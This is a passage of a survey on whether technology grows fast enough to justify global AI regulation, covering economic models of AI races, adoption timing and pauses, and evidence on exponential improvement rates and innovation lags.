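Rivalry gives actors a reason to take risks knowingly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the disaster is equally bad for every team. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a successful rival. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

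A team that cuts its precautions a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Each team keeps cutting until the two effects balance, given what the others are doing. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and μ is less than en, every team settles on a safety level of μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then

**1 − μ/(en)**

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. A higher μ reduces it, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

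| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60 percent to 20 percent, which suggests that better relations between rivals could reduce the risk as much as a rule would. Adding teams usually raises the probability of disaster, but not always. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the probability is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

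This is a good argument for international rules, since a country that forces its own team to take full precautions lowers that team's chance of winning. But the argument assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that coming second is worth much less than coming first. If customers prefer reliable systems, or several teams can share the market, teams have much less reason to skip precautions. The model also leaves out calendar time, so its result is the same whether the technology doubles every six months or every sixty years.

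Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants as rival companies that chose safe or unsafe development over about ten rounds. Participants who fell behind were the ones drawn to unsafe development. However, people playing an anonymous game have far less to lose than a real company or government.

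The table's result about information counts against transparency, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. But the teams in the 2013 model cannot make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to compete. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that share a risk of disaster can adjust their pace in response to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in this model hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Transparency may therefore be harmful unless there is an agreement, in which case it may be necessary. The same source also summarises *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed.

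### Learning before adopting

Even without a race, a society may do better to adopt a new technology slowly if it can learn about the dangers while it waits. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

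In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the probability has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. Adoption should start in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and spread from there. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60 years.

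In the model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly because potential damage grows along with capability, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. The 60-year figure should not be read as a forecast for AI. It comes from a growth rate close to the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example, and the calculation breaks down once growth reaches that rate. At 2.6 percent growth, permanent damage has a present value of about 71 times its current annual cost, but at 3.8 percent the multiple is 500.

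 It illustrates a mechanism, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The most important assumption is that people learn about the technology simply because time passes, however few sectors use it. If flaws appear mainly through use, people learn much less by waiting, and small early trials become more attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this possibility, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma, but their main example leaves it out.

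Their model also concerns the use of a technology that keeps improving whatever the regulator does. Firms adopt it too early because they do not pay for all the damage, and a government can correct this with taxes or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors. One country could do either without a treaty, as long as the damage stays within its borders. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, found that holding firms liable for harm works better in many scenarios than restricting them beforehand, depending on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. But liability is not much use if the harm is too large for the firm to pay for or leaves nobody alive to sue.

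### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the extreme case of a technology that might kill everyone. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose. Society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, here 10.

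How long society should run the AI depends greatly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Under a somewhat more cautious assumption, also standard in economics, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start at all under either assumption.

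In a second model, society takes a single risk at the outset. The cautious society accepts up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction in return for 10 percent growth, and up to 29 percent if AI also lengthens lives by halving the death rate. Jones chose the growth and risk figures for illustration, so none of these results shows whether AI is worth the risk.

His formula suggests why a global agreement would be difficult. Under the cautious assumption and a 2 percent annual risk, an average American should want to stop immediately, while someone who consumes half as much should want to continue for more than five years. Poorer countries could therefore understand the danger and still reject a strict limit, because they have more to gain from growth.

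Jones's model cannot show that slowing down is worthwhile, because the risk stays the same however long society waits. He notes that delay might be best if safety research could lower the risk first.

### When faster growth is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that slowing technology as a whole can make catastrophe more likely. They start with state risk, the danger of living at a given level of technology, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war in a world with large arsenals. Suppose a society must pass through a stage with a 0.1 percent annual risk before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. Halving the time to 50 years reduces it to about 4.9 percent. Staying at that stage permanently is the worst choice because the risk never ends.

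Wealth strengthens the effect, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the paper's simulation, the annual risk is 0.1 percent today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity's simulated chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

For state risk, the result is an argument against slowing down. A general slowdown leaves humanity exposed to existing dangers for longer and delays both the inventions and the wealth that could reduce them. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

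The case is much less clear for transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Speed makes no difference to the total risk if each dangerous experiment has the same chance of going wrong whenever it takes place, but slowing down can help if experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once. The main result also concerns speeding up all technology together, so it does not rule out differential development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and in their model, part of the benefit of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

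They also assume that governments respond well. In their own counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology speeds up, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. This is essentially the pacing problem, so anyone who doubts that governments will keep up has good reason to question whether faster growth is safer.

### What a pause could achieve

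The benefit of a delay depends on how people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that wants to limit the monthly risk from AI without delaying development so long that a rival takes the lead. The inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. The regulator can delay development by up to 12 months without losing the lead, so development can take at most 30 months.

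Without safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the regulator's limit. Research would have to halve that risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to it. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

Gan proposes spending a year on safety research alone and then following the original development schedule. By then the laboratory's computing power has quadrupled, so staying on schedule takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe even if the research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

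The fall from 75 percent to 8 depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred it from another of the forecasters' judgements, that a system of outside risk assessments could reduce the 75 percent to about 40. The timing result is more useful. A year's pause at the start adds less than two percentage points of risk, because the systems are still weak. Just before the end of full-speed development, even a complete halt would leave roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in the following month, because the dangerous system would already be running. This is state risk, and because of it a late pause may be worse than an early one of the same length.

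That model leaves out cheating, which Gan (2026) examines in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Here a leading country and a follower can agree to pause, monitor each other and respond to violations. The agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner and the other side has less time to react. If computing power quadruples every year, doubling the speed of research, as in Gan's first model, each year of the pause roughly halves the warning time. In the paper's example, verified safety research by both countries lets the agreement hold until about month 25, and cheaper monitoring extends it to about month 32.

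A country might still worry that signing makes it easy for its rival to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a verified agreement would probably be more stable than it looks, because inspection makes it hard for a defector to build a large lead before the others notice. This holds only while the verification works. A treaty could preserve the warning time by also limiting the growth of computing power, but laboratories would then lose the ability to catch up easily, which is what lets them spend a year on safety research in Gan's first model.

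## Does technical capability grow exponentially?

Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, and Acemoglu and Lensman give each technology a fixed growth rate. Researchers have tested whether real technologies behave this way, using long records of cost and performance for products ranging from memory chips to beer. Most of these technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage a year, but the percentage varies enormously from one to another.

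### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, reported in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially. In the usual version of Moore's law, it doubles about every two years. Researchers now apply the name to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year. If the cost starts at c₀ and declines at a rate m, then after t years it is

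**c = c₀e^(−mt)**

Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aeroplanes in 1936. In Wright's law, the cost depends on x, the total number of units made so far:

**c = Bx^(−w)**

B and w are constants that differ between technologies. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) explains that performance improves by a constant percentage with every doubling of the total number produced. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing.

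Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially too. Suppose that total output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. The cost then falls by 20 percent every three years, or about 7 percent a year, which is a constant rate, as in Moore's law. In general, if total output x grows exponentially at a rate g, cost falls exponentially at the rate m = wg under Wright's formula. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) confirmed it in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* with records of 62 technologies. Total output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to those Sahal's formula predicts.

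The difference between the laws matters to regulators because a cap on production slows improvement only if technologies improve with experience rather than simply with time. In that case, the cap may do more than regulators intended.

The usual data cannot show which law describes the cause. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and showed that Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's only if production fluctuates a great deal, which it rarely does. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. Military production in the Second World War provides a better test. A later study of it, cited by Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, found that growing experience and the passage of time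 contributed about equally to the fall in costs. On that evidence, limiting production would slow progress without stopping it.

### From electric motors to optical fibre

Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has measured improvement in 28 technological domains, each made up of devices that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) describes how the group chooses a measure of what buyers want, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, collects values over a range of years, and fits an exponential curve to them.

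*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists all 28 rates. The table shows eight of them, with each rate's doubling time and the growth it would produce in the 40 months that the AI Act took. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 65.1 percent means that performance rises by about 92 percent in a year.

| Domain | Rate per year | Doubling time | Growth in 40 months |
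|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 years | 1.1-fold |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12 years | 1.2-fold |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 10 years | 1.3-fold |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 1.4-fold |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 years | 2.7-fold |
| Computer processors | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 3.4-fold |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | 47.5% | 1.5 years | 4.9-fold |
| Optical transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 years | 8.8-fold |

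Barry and colleagues added hybrid corn, whose yield per acre has risen 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year. This growth is also exponential, but at those rates yield takes 29 to 58 years to double, which is slow enough for lawmakers to keep up.

The 28 domains cover only a small part of technology, and the researchers could include only those with usable records. Singh and colleagues tried to cover the rest using patents. They sorted about five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 domains. They then calculated each patent's centrality, which is high when many chains of citation between earlier and later patents pass through it. Among 30 domains whose rates of improvement had been measured, those with more central patents had improved faster. Singh's team used this relationship to estimate the rates for the remaining domains.

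The average estimated rate of improvement is 19 percent a year, but a minority of very fast domains raises it. More than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, and almost 83 percent by less than 25 percent. Only 201 improve faster than computer chips. The slowest include candles, clothes hangers and hammocks, while the 20 fastest all involve software. Of the 28 domains that researchers have measured directly, 12, or 43 percent, improve by more than 25 percent a year. The measured domains therefore seem to be unusually fast, and generalising from them will probably exaggerate the speed of the rest.

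The estimates at the top deserve much less trust. The highest is 229 percent a year, for software that manages computer networks, which would mean doubling in under four months. The fastest of the 28 measured domains improved by 65 percent a year, so the formula is extrapolating far beyond those data. It is also very sensitive, since raising a domain's average centrality by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly doubles its estimated rate. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that in the published version of the study, a different software domain comes first, with 216 percent. It is plausible that software improves quickly, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

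Even within one field, the answer depends on what people measure. Singh and colleagues estimate that a large domain of biotechnology, covering the making, detecting and copying of biological molecules, improves by 5.6 percent a year. Magee's group measured 29.3 percent for genome sequencing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the cost of sequencing DNA fell at a rate of 84 percent a year over 13 years, again with continuous compounding, so it halved about every ten months. Someone worried about engineered pathogens could cite any of these figures as the speed of biotechnology, and the highest is fifteen times the lowest.

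Some technologies do not get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Several of the 13 had short records, so some may have been improving slowly. But the inflation-adjusted price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000 over roughly the same period.

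### Forecasting the trends

Constant growth in the past is useful to a regulator only if it continues. Researchers check how often it does by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws this way. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The most complicated of the six fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

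Farmer and Lafond used Moore's law alone and made more than 6,000 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. They treat progress as a random walk with a trend, in which the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. A bad year does not get made up later, and the next year's change starts from wherever the last one ended. The expected squared error of a forecast then grows roughly in proportion to

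**τ + τ²/m**

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from error in estimating the trend. With five past changes, the formula gives 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error scales with the square root of these values, so it roughly triples. Because this is the error in the logarithm of the cost, if five-year forecasts tend to be wrong by a factor of 1.5, twenty-year forecasts tend to be wrong by a factor of about 3.6.

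The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, although they were larger than the simplest version allows because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Using 33 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond forecast that prices would continue to fall by about 10 percent a year, with a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Such forecasts are reliable enough to count against the view that nobody can say anything useful about where a technology will be in ten years. However, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so forecasts are least reliable for the technologies that regulators have the least time to respond to.

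A smooth trend can also hide sudden jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, they looked for bursts of improvement, in which the best products improved by more than about 26 percent in a year. Of these bursts, 78 percent lasted only one year. On average, the first year of a burst accounted for 79 percent of the total gain over three years.

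The second figure is less striking than it looks because every three-year period M'Hamdi and Jeong counted begins with a large advance, so the first year was bound to supply a large share. The bursts still matter, because a capability that doubles every six years on average may stand still for five and double in the sixth, and the whole jump could happen while a law that took 40 months to write was being drafted. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the jumps for 204 capabilities, but adding data on product ranges and competition between manufacturers to the record of past advances did not improve the forecasts.

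### Why capability might compound

One explanation is that inventors combine existing ideas, as Ogburn argued. Doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, so if inventors could exploit a fixed share of them, progress would be faster than exponential. Since most measured technologies improve at a steady rate, something must limit progress. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) tries to derive both the exponential curve and the large differences between domains from the way designers work. Singh and colleagues mention one likely constraint. The parts of a complex device interact, so an engineer who improves one part may have to redesign several others.

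The patent data partly support the idea that progress in one technology speeds progress in others. Domains whose patents build on central inventions improve faster, possibly because they benefit from advances elsewhere. The number of patents in a domain, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2 percent of the variation in estimated rates of improvement. Pharmaceuticals, for example, have an enormous number of patents but improve by an estimated 7 percent a year.

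Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, makes the stronger claim that the growth rate itself rises. He argues that two feedback loops cause this. People use each generation of tools to make the next, which produces exponential growth, and they put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds that growth up. His main evidence is that speed per dollar, across 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

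Kurzweil has some independent support for his claim about computing. Farmer and Lafond note that other long-term studies of computers also found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of about 50 years or less. But Kurzweil extends the claim to technology as a whole, where the evidence is much weaker. In the other records, a constant rate with random shocks describes progress well. At horizons beyond 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found signs that progress was slightly slower than a constant rate would predict, though they had less data at those horizons.

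Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. One way to reach 20,000 is to apply the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, whereas smooth doubling gives about 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has a unit for a year of progress. We can count transistors or watts per dollar, but we have no comparable way to add the progress from the World Wide Web to the progress from a new vaccine.

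### S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Computing had already moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected chip makers to be unable to shrink transistors further by 2019. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, describes the growth he envisions as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last. An S-curve starts out exponential, then slows and levels off near a ceiling. *The real cost of sequencing* also explains decades of exponential improvement in electronics as the sum of many S-curves.

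The weak point is the assumption that a new curve will always begin in time. Berleant and colleagues studied the lifespans of spacecraft sent to the Moon, planets and other bodies. Over the whole space age, lifespans doubled about every seven years, but most of that improvement came before the 1990s. For later missions led by NASA, the American space agency, lifespans kept growing but took 17 years to double, less than half the rate for the whole period.

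The best-known S-curve is the logistic curve. If y is the level of a capability, k its initial growth rate and L its ceiling, then y grows at a rate of

**k(1 − y/L)**

While y is small compared with L, the proportional growth rate is almost exactly k, and growth looks exponential. Suppose a capability stands at 1 and its ceiling is either 100 or 1,000. Its growth rate is 99 percent of k in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second. That difference is too small to detect in ordinary data, even though the capability will end up ten times as high in the second case.

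*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that some curves are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect data from before that point would contain no information about the ceiling. Early data give good estimates of the growth rate but poor estimates of the ceiling, and this reverses after the midpoint.

Neither people who extend an exponential indefinitely nor those who reply that "every exponential is really an S-curve" have evidence of how far away the ceiling is. The second group has a poor record. M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak since then, while production has risen. A paper published in July 2020 used S-curves to predict 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the true number was at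 least ten times as high by the following year. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, gives a technical reason for such errors: curve-fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow.

Some of the argument about S-curves comes from confusing performance with adoption. Benson and Magee (2018) distinguish the two in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*. The share of people who use a product has to follow something like an S-curve, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, while the product's performance can keep improving exponentially. Singh and colleagues add that when performance does level off, it often does so only for one company or component, while the wider domain continues to improve. That is a fair reading of the records so far, though a few decades of data cannot rule out a later limit.

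For regulation, whether there is a ceiling on capability matters less than whether that ceiling is above the level at which the technology becomes dangerous, because a slowdown after that point does not help much.

### Falling research productivity

Steady growth may also be getting more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued that it has needed ever more researchers. They treat growth as the product of two things:

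**growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

If a technology keeps growing at the same rate while the number of researchers doubles, each researcher contributes half as much to growth. When productivity falls like this, growth slows unless somebody keeps paying for more researchers. Kurzweil's second feedback loop involves the same flow of resources, but he expects it to accelerate growth, whereas Bloom and colleagues see it as keeping growth from slowing.

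*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reviews the dispute over this claim. Some critics reply that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce or that the measurements are flawed. Others think research is as efficient as ever but produces fewer discoveries that disrupt existing technology. These explanations have critics too. Magee found that performance grew exponentially even in domains where the number of patents did not. This is some evidence against the view that growth always needs exponentially rising effort, but patents are an imperfect measure of effort.

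The evidence on disruption comes mostly from citations. A patent counts as disruptive if later patents cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such research, includes a 2017 study by Funk and Owen-Smith, who examined 2.9 million American patents and found that patents had become less disruptive between 1977 and 2005. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists a similar result that does not depend on citations. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used data such as the rate at which new firms appear, and found that "creative destruction" had fallen substantially in the United States over twenty years.

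Capability can keep compounding even as patents become less disruptive. A chip that is twice as dense as the previous one but uses the same design principles is not disruptive by this measure. Computing improved enormously between 1977 and 2005, while patents were becoming less disruptive.

AI could change the relationship between research effort and technical growth. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that publications per researcher have risen sharply and that AI-assisted work is receiving a growing share of citations. Experiments on writing and coding found clear gains, mostly for less-skilled workers. These results measure output, and a researcher who publishes twice as many papers doesn't necessarily advance any technology twice as much. The review also cites evidence that leading AI models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry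 and physics, with correlations above 0.8, so checking one model's answer against another's may catch fewer errors than scientists expect. The effect on growth could be larger if AI systems can do the research themselves. Laboratories could then add researchers as fast as they add computing power, and growth could continue or even accelerate while each unit of effort achieves less.

### Speed and the case for control

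Capability therefore grows exponentially in most technologies with good records, but the rates differ too much for one figure to describe them all. Someone who argues from the speed of "technology" in general is assuming the growth rate of chips and software, which most technologies do not share. The argument for regulation needs a measured growth rate for the particular capability that could do harm.

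## Has the time from discovery to use become shorter?

The argument for global regulation depends on a short lag between invention and use as well as on exponential growth. The common belief that this lag has shrunk comes in large part from one small American study from the 1960s, which was the source for Toffler's claim that it had fallen by more than 60 percent. Later researchers have used much larger samples, but most of them measured how long a technology took to spread after its first use.

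### Lynn's twenty innovations

In 1964, when many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, Congress set up a commission to study technical change. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966), summarises research by Frank Lynn on 20 major innovations. Lynn divided the lag into two stages. Incubation runs from the basic discovery and proof that it is technically feasible until somebody recognises its commercial potential and commits money to it. Commercial development then lasts until the product or process reaches the market. The table gives the averages in years.

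| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The total fell by 23 years, and 21 of those came from shorter incubation. Commercial development shrank only from seven years to five over the whole period, and it took slightly longer between the wars than before them, although the commission wrote that every step had accelerated.

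The difference matters because regulators have little to regulate during incubation, when nobody has worked out what the discovery is for. Once a firm has invested in a definite product, officials can see roughly what is coming, and five years is still longer than the 40 months the AI Act took. If Lynn's figures are right, most of the time society lost came from the period when it would not have known what to prepare for.

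The lag also varied with the source of funding, averaging 19 years for innovations developed with federal funds and 31 for privately funded ones, with the entire gap in incubation. One likely reason, given in the National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014), is that proving a discovery can work in practice is often prohibitively expensive and risky, which delays the use of many discoveries. A government that badly wants a weapon can pay for this work immediately, which is how the United States got from the discovery of fission to a bomb in less than seven years. Averages for commercial innovations may therefore overstate the warning time for the technologies that most worry advocates of global regulation.

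The commission also drew on work by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who examined 12 innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Mansfield found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past. On average, 14 years passed between an invention and its first introduction, and it took another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in the industry to follow. The commission considered these estimates close to Lynn's. But Mansfield's innovations were all industrial, and Lynn's industrial innovations took an average of 34 years, compared with Mansfield's 14. The two men may have started counting at different points, since a basic discovery can come long before the invention.

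The commission concluded that the pace of change had increased, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred". Outside farming, output per hour of work had grown by 2 percent a year before the end of the Second World War and by 2.5 percent afterwards. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that there should be no thought of deliberately slowing technology. Two decades later, a National Academies panel, in *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*, found no general increase in the rates at which Americans were inventing, introducing or adopting technologies.

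### How selection can shorten a lag

The three periods average fewer than seven innovations each, so one or two unusual cases could change a period's mean by years. The mix of products may also have changed. Lynn's consumer innovations took an average of 20 years, compared with 34 for industrial ones. If the early group was 80 percent industrial and the postwar group 80 percent consumer, the overall average would fall by more than eight years even if the average for each type stayed the same. Lynn's published averages do not show how much the mix changed.

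Grouping innovations by date of discovery can cause a more serious error. Suppose that the lag from discovery to use is always equally likely to be anything from 5 to 40 years, so old discoveries have an average lag of 22.5 years. A researcher in 1966 who looks up the discoveries of 1950 will find only lags of 5 to 16 years, which average 10.5, because discoveries with longer lags are not yet in use. The average lag seems to have more than halved, although the distribution of lags has not changed. More than two thirds of the 1950 discoveries will come into use after 1966, and by 1990 the average for the whole group will be 22.5 years.

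Lynn's results do not seem open to this error. Commercial development of all 20 innovations had begun by 1950, so anything discovered in 1945 or later could have incubated for about five years at most. Yet incubation in the postwar group averaged nine years. Lynn must have grouped the innovations by a later date, such as the start of development, and measured back to the discovery, however old it was. But if that date was the start of development, the whole postwar group comes from the six years from 1945 to 1950 and is probably very small.

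Grouping innovations by date of use also creates a bias, but a milder one. When the number of discoveries is growing, recent discoveries outnumber old ones, so a larger share of the innovations that reach the market in any year have short lags. With lags spread evenly from 5 to 40 years again, the average is 22.5 years if the annual number of discoveries is constant, but only about 16 if it doubles every ten years. Faster growth in discoveries could therefore shorten the measured lag by several years even if people were no quicker to put ideas to use.

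The grouping matters in real data too. The textbook chapter *How Is Science Done?* lists 18 ideas, from photography to roll-on deodorant, with the year each was conceived and the year it was made to work. Sorting the same intervals in two ways gives quite different trends.

| Period | Average lag, grouped by conception | Average lag, grouped by realisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 26 years (8 ideas) | 25 years (4 ideas) |
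| 1920–44 | 19 years (5 ideas) | 23 years (5 ideas) |
| 1945 or later | 7 years (5 ideas) | 14 years (9 ideas) |

The lag falls by three quarters in one column and by about two fifths in the other. Some of the decline remains under the better grouping, but 18 assorted ideas are weak evidence about technology in general.

Many of the dates are also debatable. The textbook counts from 1919 for nuclear energy, which gives a lag of 26 years, about four times the lag counted from the discovery of fission. For antibiotics it counts from 1910, 18 years before Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin. End dates can be just as uncertain. Klein's review *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977) reports that most of 27 major electrical and mechanical innovations took more than ten years, but some of its dates of commercial success are estimates. Very short lags are not new. Doctors were using X-rays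 by January 1896, about a month after the discovery became known.

Every list of this kind also leaves out the inventions that nobody ever used. The historian David Edgerton observes in *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, that historians have described the invention of only some of the technologies that later succeeded. An average lag of 14 years therefore does not mean that a typical discovery will be in use within 14 years, since many are never used. A regulator who acted on every promising discovery would spend a lot of time on ones that never came into use.

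### Rivals and ordinary users

Many claims about shrinking lags mix up the time until somebody first uses a technology, the time until rivals have it, and the time until most people do. The textbook gives the videotape recorder a lag of six years, from 1950 to 1956. But Synthesis' *diffusion of new technologies* (2011), a blog post that dates the invention to 1952, points out that few people owned a recorder until the late 1970s, when the integrated circuits inside it became much cheaper. The recorder's lag is therefore short or long depending on which end date someone picks.

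The time before competitors enter a market has probably fallen the most. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations and measured how long each had been on the market before competitors began to enter. The average was almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. The selection problem could affect the last group, because recent products that still had no competitors might be missing from the sample, but this seems unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold fall.

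This lag matters because it affects how many actors a regulator has to deal with. While only one firm makes a product, one country's government can often control it by dealing with that firm. The average lag of 3.4 years is about 41 months, almost exactly as long as the AI Act took. A government that proposed a similar law on the day a product went on sale would therefore finish at about the time competitors arrived, whereas in 1900 it would have had another three decades before they did.

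### Adoption across countries

The largest studies compare countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long after a technology's invention each country adopted it, using records of 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. For most countries the records start too late to show the adoption date directly, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of the later growth. The use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then more gradually, so a country whose curve is still steep probably adopted the technology recently. This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from an American steamboat patent of 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

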